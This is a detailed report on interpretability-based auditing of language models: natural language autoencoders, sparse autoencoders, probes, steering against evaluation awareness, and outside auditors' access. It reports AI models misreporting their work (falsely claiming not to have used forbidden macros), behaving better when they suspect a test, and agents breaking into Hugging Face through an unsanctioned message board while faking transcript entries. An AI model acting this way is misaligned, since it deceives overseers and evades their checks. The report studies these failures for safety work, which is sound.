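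The SAE may have succeeded because of its training data, since an SAE is unlikely to have a feature for something absent from that data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which AI agents replaced the human auditors. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the faulty model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the flaws.

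Some techniques that don't use activations also produced clues. Auditors wrote the start of the model's answer as if it were a private note, and the model's continuation sometimes included a statement that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. When auditors had the model write the user's messages as well as its own, the user messages sometimes included questions about what the model had learned to hide.

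### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool meant to find a hidden aim without help from the training data. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same basic plan as an SAE, except that the middle step is a passage of English instead of a list of features. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

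loss = average of ‖**h** − **ĥ**‖²,

where **h** is the activation and **ĥ** is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from this error in the ordinary way. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because language models aren't ordinarily trained to take activations in place of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies preliminary training on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They had asked Opus to describe what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of a piece of text. The reconstructions accounted for 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this stage, and 60–80% after reinforcement learning.

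The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The descriptions contain some false statements. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's description of a text about Korean historical records included a source that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several nearby tokens. Claims about the model's internal reasoning are much harder for an auditor to check than claims about the text, which the auditor can compare with the text itself.

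### What it costs to read activations this way

The verbalizer has the same architecture as the model it describes, so each token it writes takes about as much compute as a token of the original reply. It writes about 500 tokens per activation, so describing the activation at every token of a reply takes roughly 500 times the compute of writing the reply. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, that is about 2.5 billion times the compute of running a linear probe on one layer.

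Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table assumes that a verbalizer for Fable would cost as much to run as Fable. Anthropic's own costs are presumably lower than its public prices.

| Activations read | Tokens written by the verbalizer | Cost at $40 per million |
|---|---|---|
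| 50 from one transcript | 25,000 | $1 |
| 50 from each of 10,000 transcripts | 250 million | $10,000 |
| All in one 10,000-token transcript | 5 million | $200 |
| All in a day's traffic of a trillion tokens | 500 trillion | $20 billion |

The comparison is worse for transcripts that consist mostly of input, such as files an agent has read, because at these prices explaining an input token costs 2,500 times as much as processing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and agents' transcripts are often longer than that.

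People could not read this much output anyway. If a 500-token description takes a minute and a half to read, the 10,000 descriptions in the third row would take 250 hours. So auditors have to pick a few tokens to examine or leave most of the reading to another language model.

Training an NLA is less of an obstacle than running one. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at $3 an hour. That is less than a sixth of the estimated time for training a cross-layer transcoder on the much smaller Gemma 2 9B. The researchers warn that training may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale, but if GPU time grows in proportion to active parameters, a model with a trillion would need about 21,000 GPU-hours, or $64,000. This estimate leaves out the preliminary training and assumes that a larger model needs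 no more steps, but a frontier developer could pay many times that amount. A developer also may not need a new NLA for every version of a model. Anthropic typically starts from an early snapshot, and the NLAs seem to work on related versions, though the researchers did not study this carefully.

### Faults found in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the NLA descriptions had referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. The user's mention of vodka doesn't seem to explain this, because the references to Russian began before that word and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers guessed that some training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and then found such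 data.

In this case the descriptions gave the staff an idea they could confirm by other means. A probe would have been little use because nobody had thought of the problem, so nobody could have labelled examples of it.

Another fault appeared when the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve a math problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492. The right answer was 491, and Opus reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result. The descriptions suggested that Opus had worked out the answer before calling the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to mislead. An attribution graph also suggested that Opus had worked out the answer itself. It showed a feature for numbers ending in 91 on the original problem, competing with one for numbers ending in 92 on the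 tool's output.

The audit of Claude Mythos Preview found behavior closer to concealment. During training, the model received an instruction not to use macros, which are small stored programs. It used one anyway and set a variable stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions included reasoning about how to mislead a grader, which did not appear in the model's text. A reviewer could have caught the false statement without an NLA by comparing the code with the instruction. The descriptions add a possible motive, but nobody can check it directly.

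The researchers used a simpler case to test whether such descriptions match something that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at one token. Opus gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

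### The auditing game with AI auditors

Anthropic also ran the 2025 game again, this time with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. The agent won if it discovered that the faulty model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won 12–15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without the training data. They had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the aim behind them.

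A 13% success rate is a clear improvement on tools that almost never worked, but most investigations still failed. If runs are independent, a developer needs about 17 of them at that rate for a 90% chance that at least one is right. Most of the 17 reports would be wrong, and the developer would have to find out which to believe.

The test may also favour NLAs. The verbalizer began as a copy of the faulty model, so it already contained what that model had learned about the invented flaws. Its descriptions may partly reflect this knowledge rather than the activations. If so, they could still give an auditor leads, but they would be weaker evidence of what the model was processing at a given moment. The researchers also adjusted the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, though they settled the rules before grading the full set of runs.

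When the agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the documents about the flaws, they did well without an NLA and gained nothing from adding one. They did worse when they could search all of the training data, because they mostly searched the later stages of training. A developer should therefore have auditors search the training data before trying more elaborate methods. The NLA is most useful when no document describes the cause.

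The NLA's success depended heavily on which layer it read. The NLA that produced text about reward models read a layer just before the middle of the network. One that read a layer two-thirds of the way through produced text about particular habits but never about the reward models. Reading another layer requires another NLA, and an auditor has no reliable way to know in advance which layer matters.

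### Measuring and suppressing test awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users. Auditors can count how often a model says it suspects a test, but it may have this suspicion, known as evaluation awareness, without saying so. For Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a language model check the NLA's descriptions at those tokens for references to a test. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the description at any of the 50 tokens contained such a reference.

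By this measure, Opus showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although its output never stated this. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1% in real Claude.ai conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to train on. It exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus's output never mentioned a test.

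A transcript counts as aware if the checking model flags any one of its 50 descriptions, so the measure is sensitive to small errors. If the model wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, it would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The low rate on real conversations suggests that errors are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text.

The measure can miss cases too. In a test where Opus could blackmail an engineer, Opus stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The replies were thousands of tokens long, and the 50 tokens sampled at random usually missed the short passage where Opus stated it. Running the NLA on all of a 5,000-token reply would have taken a hundred times as much compute.

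Measuring awareness does not show whether it changes behaviour. To find out, researchers can suppress it and run the test again. In the Sonnet 4.5 audit, suppressing representations connected with tests made the model misbehave more in some scenarios. For Opus 4.6, the researchers compared activations on a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing with those on a matched prompt. At each layer *l* they computed

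**v**ₗ = activation on the test prompt − activation on the matched prompt.

They then added a multiple of **v**ₗ to every layer while the model wrote its replies. A negative multiple pushes the model away from the idea of a test. At a strength of −0.1, the added vector was about a tenth the size of a typical activation in the middle of the network, small enough that the replies generally stayed coherent.

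The audit steered the model at strengths from 0 to −0.1 on nine alignment evaluations. On six, the model showed almost no sign of awareness even without steering. On the other three, both stated awareness and the NLA's measure fell steadily as the steering got stronger. In a separate experiment, on all six evaluations tested, steering at +0.1 raised the NLA's measure and steering at −0.1 lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to sound more like real requests also tended to lower it.

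These results support the NLA's measure, which changed as expected each time. They are weaker evidence of how Opus would act with real users. A direction computed from two prompts could also represent something else, such as general wariness, and that might cause a change in behaviour after steering.

Steering adds little arithmetic. For a model with the dimensions of Gemma 3 27B, steering every layer takes about 333,000 additions per token. Most of the compute goes to generating new replies at each steering strength, so a test at five strengths takes five times as much compute as the original evaluation.

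The same direction could serve as a linear probe, like those Goodfire built to detect cheating. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that linear probes might also detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't state. Evaluation awareness is now a known behavior that can be provoked with a prompt, so a developer should try a probe first.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's researchers relied on a single SAE for Mythos Preview. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the system card, they trained it on a snapshot of the model from post-training, at about two-thirds of the model's depth. They used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. The features included ones for strategic manipulation, getting around security and avoiding suspicion.

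The SAE also helped monitor training. *Section 4b*, from the same set of summaries, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from post-training and checked them for features linked to reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress. Watching a few known features takes little compute, and checking only a sample of transcripts reduces it further. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* adds that Anthropic suppressed signs of unstated test awareness in Mythos Preview to see whether its behaviour changed.

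Using one SAE at one depth is a real limitation, given that the NLA at two-thirds of the model's depth missed the hidden aim in the auditing game. Compute was probably not the reason for using only one, since the estimates for Gemma Scope 2 suggest that a large developer has enough compute for an SAE on every layer. But someone would then have to label and search many times as many features.

Anthropic kept the approach for Opus 4.7 and later models. For Mythos 5, it reports interpretability results suggesting that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while taking them. If a model already represents such actions as forbidden, more training on what is allowed would do little to prevent them.

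Digital Applied (2026) summarises another result from the Mythos 5 card. In coding environments where a model could easily game the grader, about 24% of training episodes showed hidden awareness of grading. This awareness affected how the model presented its work rather than the code itself. The model almost never stated this awareness, so a text monitor looking for such statements would have missed most of these episodes.

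The main change in Anthropic's assessment of risk came with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, when it raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. None of this interpretability work seems to have prompted it.

By the time Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an AI agent was doing much of the reading. The agent used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected a state, such as evaluation awareness, to a specific choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts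 scored at least 6 for evaluation awareness, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The criticism seems right insofar as the 43% figure is meant to inform a judgement about safety. A model that recognises a test might choose more cautious wording or might decide not to cheat, and both could count towards the 43%.

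An outside experiment suggests the effect can be large. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2's cheating on a tempting task fell from 34% to 7% when a line was added saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment, so peralice calls the result very tentative.

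Suppose awareness cut misbehaviour by the same proportion in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts and had no effect in the rest. The true rate of misbehaviour would then be about 1.5 times the measured one. An underestimate of that size would be tolerable for common, minor faults, but far more serious if awareness improved behaviour mainly in the scenarios with the highest stakes, which also look most like tests.

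In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low. But when a model's awareness of being tested affects its choices in more than two-fifths of an audit's transcripts, nobody can rely on the good behaviour in that audit without steering experiments or evidence from real use.

### Anthropic's priorities and other developers' reports

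Lindsey explains in the December 2026 statement that Anthropic's interpretability team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team mainly studies misalignment that models do not put into words and the causes of unwanted behaviour, and also does basic research on how models think and generalise.

Part of the motivation is that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team has put significant effort into working out why, since such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Each investigation involves only a few transcripts, so the team can use NLAs and attribution graphs.

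Anthropic is also working on ways to read activations that take less compute than an NLA. In October 2026 it described an improved version of its Jacobian lens, which applies a single linear map to a layer's activations and outputs words for the concepts found there. For a model as wide as Gemma 3 27B, such a map would take about 58 million FLOPs per token, and scoring every word in the vocabulary would bring the total to about 5% of a forward pass. That is still a lot of compute for live traffic, but roughly a ten-thousandth of what an NLA uses. Because the lens outputs isolated words, it leaves more interpretation to the person using it. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary.

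In its safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which Lindsey cites, OpenAI found that the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This result cannot be compared with Anthropic's 43%, because it measures what a monitor can learn from text, while Anthropic's figure comes from activations. OpenAI does read activations in the probes it runs on its internal traffic. Google's most detailed public results are for its misuse probes in Gemini and the SAEs it trained on Gemma. Smith and the rest of Google DeepMind's interpretability team choose problems where they think they have a comparative advantage, and judge their progress by empirical results. An outsider cannot tell from any of this whether one company's model hides more than another's.

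Anthropic has not disclosed the compute or staff time that went into its audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the GPU time for training an NLA on Gemma, but not on any Claude model. Their paper has 20 authors, though most of their work presumably went into developing the method. The 90 minutes in the 2025 game is one researcher's time, with a ready-made SAE and a model known to have something wrong with it.

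Staff time is probably the larger cost. Sampling 10,000 transcripts with an NLA would cost $10,000, the same as two and a half weeks of one researcher's work at $100 an hour. To explain the replies in Russian, staff had to study transcripts in five languages, form a theory about the training data and then find the faulty examples.

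## What outside auditors can run, with and without the weights

Anthropic's staff ran these audits on the company's own models, with access to the weights. Outsiders who want to check the results or look for faults that Anthropic missed can use the same tools only as far as their access allows.

### Five levels of access

Text-only access is the lowest level. The auditor sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Developers may also provide versions of the model without refusal training or safety filters. This access is enough to run a text monitor, but not any of the five interpretability tools. An auditor can run the text through an open model and read that model's activations instead, though this is less accurate.

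Some developers also show the probability of each possible next token. If a model has a 2% chance of giving a forbidden answer, the auditor can read that figure directly instead of sampling hundreds of replies to estimate it. But these probabilities are only the output of the computation. To study the earlier steps, the auditor needs permission to read activations or, at the next level, to overwrite them and compute gradients. The highest level is full access to the weights, including permission to copy them.

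| Tool | Lowest access it needs |
|---|---|
| Probe | Readable activations, often at one layer |
| Sparse autoencoder | Readable activations, for billions of tokens during training |
| Transcoder | Readable activations at both the input and the output of an MLP |
| Activation patching | Writable activations, plus output probabilities to measure the effect |
| Attribution graph | Readable activations at every layer and gradients from a modified backward pass, plus writable activations to test the result |

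None of the tools requires the auditor to hold a copy of the weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes "de facto white-box" access, where auditors can run any process they like on a model but cannot copy its parameters. According to the paper's comparison, this allows every technique that holding the weights allows.

Training a probe takes far less data than training an SAE, which matters if activations have to leave the developer's servers. In a model as wide as Kimi K3, one layer's activation for one token takes about 14 kilobytes. A probe trained on one averaged activation from each of 20,000 conversations needs 287 megabytes. An SAE trained on 8 billion tokens needs 115 terabytes, about 80 times the size of Kimi K3's weights at 4 bits. An auditor could easily copy the probe's data to another machine, but would have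 to train the SAE where the activations were.

Proposals for auditors' access tend not to separate reading a model's internals from changing the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) recommends three packages. The smallest is text-only, the middle one adds output probabilities and training on the auditor's own data, and only the largest lists activations. A developer who followed the middle list exactly would let auditors retrain the model but not run a linear probe on it. That may be an oversight, because elsewhere the paper includes a limited view of activations in the middle kind of access.

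### The argument for more than text

Casper and colleagues argue that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They also can't study parts of the system separately, so they can't tell, for example, whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer who knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

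Auditors can use gradients to search systematically for harmful prompts, and they can train the model further to bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. These are strong arguments for deeper access but only partly for interpretability, because an auditor could use gradients to find jailbreaks without examining the model's internal features.

*The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and AVERI, makes the stronger and more recent argument for reading activations. Apollo, which tests models for deception, is concerned that models' awareness of being evaluated can make text-only results a poor guide to how they act elsewhere. In Apollo's work on OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning.

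That experiment required permission to edit the model's written reasoning, which is less than access to activations. But editing text can't remove a suspicion the model never writes down. Apollo cites Anthropic's results on Mythos Preview, where probes and an activation verbalizer found unstated awareness of testing at a rate of 6.5%, while the model stated it at a rate of 0.8%. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get activations by default wherever there is reasonable suspicion of evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. Apollo would benefit from such a rule because it does this kind of testing, but the evidence it cites comes mostly from developers' own reports.

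*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that text-only access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also argues that the same methods work on any model and that the results show how the system really behaves. That last claim looks weaker now than in 2024, given how much one line about a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating. The paper does not settle when auditors need deeper access.

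Casper and colleagues also ask for outside-the-box access, their term for access to training data, code, documentation and internal test results. Anthropic's auditing game supports this request at least as well as the request for activations, because the best team found the hidden aim through the training data. An auditor who could negotiate for only one would often do better with the data than with activations.

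### Theft, secrecy and staff time

Developers worry most about theft. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the whole product, and even limited access reveals something about the model. Charnock and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a model's architecture from its output probabilities. A single raw activation reveals even more, because the number of values in it is the model's width.

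Details of safety measures can leak too. An auditor who closely tests a misuse classifier learns how to get past it, and one who works for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Audits also take staff time to build the secure interface, supervise the auditors and answer their questions, often in the weeks before a release, when the people who know the model are busiest.

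Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries can handle most of this: temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements, supervised reading rooms and a single person assigned to liaise with the auditor. They are probably right about theft of the weights, because the auditor doesn't need a copy. Time looks like the harder problem. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an auditor who arrived with labelled examples could fit and test a probe, but could hardly train SAEs, label the features and follow up on the results.

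### An open model with 3 trillion parameters

For an open model, an auditor needs only enough hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3 with about 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. In October 2026 Moonshot said that it would release the weights on November 4. The memory they take up is

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

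An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and hosting companies usually rent these chips in servers of eight. The table uses an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, but actual prices vary between providers. The last column covers 20 working days of eight hours each.

| Precision | Weights | H100s needed to hold them | H100s in full servers | Cost per hour | Cost of 20 working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
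| 4 bits | 1.5 terabytes | 19 | 24 | $72 | $11,520 |
| 8 bits | 3 terabytes | 38 | 40 | $120 | $19,200 |

The servers have 420 gigabytes left over at 4 bits and 200 at 8 bits, which the auditor needs for activations and cached text. Nvidia's newer B300 chips have 288 gigabytes each, so one server of eight can hold the 4-bit version. Kimi K3 already uses a 4-bit format, and if K3.1 Pro does too, the auditor has no reason to pay for 8 bits. The 3 trillion figure may be Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion rounded up, since further training doesn't normally add parameters, but the 4-bit version would need the same number of servers either way.

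A common method of retraining the whole model needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 48 terabytes for a model with 3 trillion parameters. That would fill 600 H100s and cost $1,800 an hour. Auditors can greatly reduce both the memory and the cost by training only a small add-on to the model.

The next table lists the estimated compute for each interpretability tool. The estimates assume that K3.1 Pro has the same width, number of layers and number of active parameters as Kimi K3, and that the chips run as efficiently as Ameisen and colleagues assumed for training transcoders.

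| Task | FLOPs | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect activations for a probe from 20,000 conversations of 500 tokens | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 1.2 | $3.50 |
| Patch every layer at every token of one 1,000-token prompt | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 11 | $32 |
| Train an SAE with 262,144 features on one layer | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 1,000 | $3,100 |
| Train one such SAE on each of 93 layers | 1.8 × 10²² | 10,000 | $31,000 |
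| Train a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features | 9.9 × 10²³ | 550,000 | $1.7 million |

For the single SAE, nine-tenths of the compute goes into running Kimi on 8 billion tokens to produce the activations. The same run can also provide activations for training SAEs on the other layers, so 93 SAEs take only ten times as much compute as one. The transcoder estimate uses the same number of features and training tokens as Anthropic used for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

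Actual costs could be several times higher, because a model spread over three servers leaves chips idle while data moves between them. In a personal blog post, *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) notes that a model the size of Kimi K3 takes "serious compute to open", which is true for an individual. Only the last row looks unaffordable for a funded audit organisation, which would probably spend more on staff than on chips for the other four.

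An auditor who needs only the model's text output is better off using Moonshot's API than renting hardware. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so having the model read ten million tokens costs $20.

Such an audit covers only the weights that Moonshot publishes. A company that uses the model may have trained it further or added its own filters, and an outsider can't see that from the download. Developers who release weights also rarely release the training data, so the auditor of an open model may lack the most useful evidence.

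### METR's six days at OpenAI

The developer of a closed model controls what an auditor sees, even after a serious incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. About 1,200 of them had been communicating on a message board they were not supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings that August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

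The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol as a reader, and they used about $400,000 worth. They could not query the main model involved, an unreleased research model. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either.

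Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone read the model's activations. Henry found no uses of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. This matters because the agents had worked on ways to falsify their transcripts. METR found clear evidence of faked commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. The fakes it found were all small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out better ones it had missed.

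With access to the model, the investigators could have replayed the transcripts through it and read its activations, perhaps with a probe for concealment. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged three million tokens and the model were the size of Kimi K3, the replay would cost about $1,400, not counting the extra computation for very long texts. That is far less than the $400,000 in credits for reading the text. Training a probe that worked on agents of this kind would be harder than paying for the replay, and the replay would still depend on the transcripts being accurate.

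It is also unclear whether access to activations was needed to give enough warning of the break-in. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitor of written reasoning, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day beforehand.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, the leaders of frontier companies committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts. One reason is that outside tests have usually covered the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded assessments run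 continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests or internal use reveal attempts to do so, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project at OpenAI's offices.

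The table lists the access given in each arrangement. Most entries come from OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The last row draws on Charnock and colleagues' account of AISI's earlier work.

| Evaluator | Access | Does it include activations? |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals, read through Goodfire's own platform | Yes |
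| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, staff | Not listed |
| METR at OpenAI, from November | Samples from checkpoints of the largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts and monitoring records | Not listed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal alignment evaluations | Not listed |
| METR at OpenAI, August | Transcripts, agents' messages, staff; no queries to the main model | No |
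| AISI at OpenAI and Anthropic | Several versions of safety classifiers, with their scores, design details and known weaknesses | Not listed |

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access to a closed model, so Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks like the first public one of its kind. It is not much like an audit, because the findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor and debug training runs. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns.

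Goodfire's independence is also open to question. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times over the summer. Mowshowitz relays a report that Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour. But Goodfire sells interpretability tools, has Anthropic as an investor and has discussed a sale to OpenAI, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with the developers it examines.

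Apollo will have the broadest evidence of the four, but the published list does not include the activations it asked for in May. The list does include "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which may cover activations. Apollo's fourth question is whether reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. That is hard to answer fully from text alone, because a model may not write that reasoning down.

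Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. The publication terms are more encouraging. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

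### Scores, remote interfaces and secure rooms

If an auditor and a developer can't agree on open access to activations, they have several options between that and text-only access. The option that reveals least is for the developer to run the auditor's probe. The auditor supplies labelled examples, and the developer runs the model on them and fits the probe. The auditor then sends a second, unlabelled set of texts, and the developer returns one score for each.

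Because the auditor kept the second set of labels, the scores fairly measure how well the detector separates the two classes. But the auditor can't tell how the developer produced the scores. A developer could return the output of a good text monitor, or run the probe on a different model from the one it serves. The developer also sees the test texts, which makes them less useful for the next audit.

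The developer has to limit how many probes it runs, because an auditor who can choose the probes' weights could use them to extract the model's activations. A probe with a weight of 1 on one number in the activation and 0 on all the others returns that number, so 7,168 such probes would return a complete activation from a model as wide as Kimi K3. This kind of extraction is much harder if the developer fits the probes itself from labelled examples.

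Apollo proposes something similar for steering. A developer that suppresses evaluation awareness in its own tests would offer outsiders a version of the model with the same steering applied. The auditor would see only the model's text, not its activations, and the steering would add negligible compute. The auditor could repeat Anthropic's comparison of behaviour with and without steering, and should also ask for a version steered in a random direction as a control.

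Remote interfaces allow much more. The auditor sends a short program, the developer's servers run it on the model, and the auditor receives the permitted results. Researchers already run experiments this way on open models that someone else hosts. If the interface supports writing and gradients, an auditor can use all five tools and test whether a feature affects the model's answers, instead of relying on the developer's word. Comparing the interface's answers with those of the public service on the same prompts gives some assurance that both run the same model.

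A limit on outgoing data makes copying the weights slow. At one gigabyte a day, an auditor could export the 287 megabytes for a probe in about seven hours, while 1.5 terabytes of weights would take more than four years. Even a small amount of data can reveal the architecture, so the limit would not protect it. Because the developer can see every program the auditor runs, it learns what the auditor suspects.

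In a secure facility, the auditor works on the developer's premises and machines, and takes out only approved notes. METR's investigation shows the benefit of this access. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the attack. After METR reported that this left gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. To check how complete the collection was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. An auditor who received only probe scores could not have discovered that transcripts were missing.

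The same combination would suit an interpretability audit. An auditor on the premises could watch the developer load the deployed weights, choose the prompts on the spot and compare the probe's scores with the raw activations. An on-site audit takes more staff time than a remote interface, and the developer still controls publication. OpenAI limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, and METR had to paraphrase some of the rest.

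Cryptography may eventually let an auditor confirm a result without trusting or visiting the developer. In a secure enclave, special hardware runs an agreed computation so that neither side can see the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a computation ran correctly on particular weights, without revealing them. Either could confirm whether a probe's score came from the right model. Charnock and colleagues think both need to become more efficient on large computations before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

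### What the law requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to mentioning interpretability. Apollo notes that the code's description of adequate access for in-house evaluators includes activations, gradients and logits, "as appropriate". For outside evaluators, the code calls for appropriate access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think the minimum is probably text-only access that includes the model's written reasoning and versions with fewer safety measures. They consider white-box access to be beyond the current state of the art.

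A developer can therefore probably follow the code without giving outsiders access to any activations. That could change if such access became normal practice, because the code's standards refer to the state of the art. The code sets a firmer standard for time, treating at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators got a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Article 92 of the AI Act itself gives regulators a stronger power. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. This could include access to activations, but the power belongs only to the Commission, not to independent auditors.

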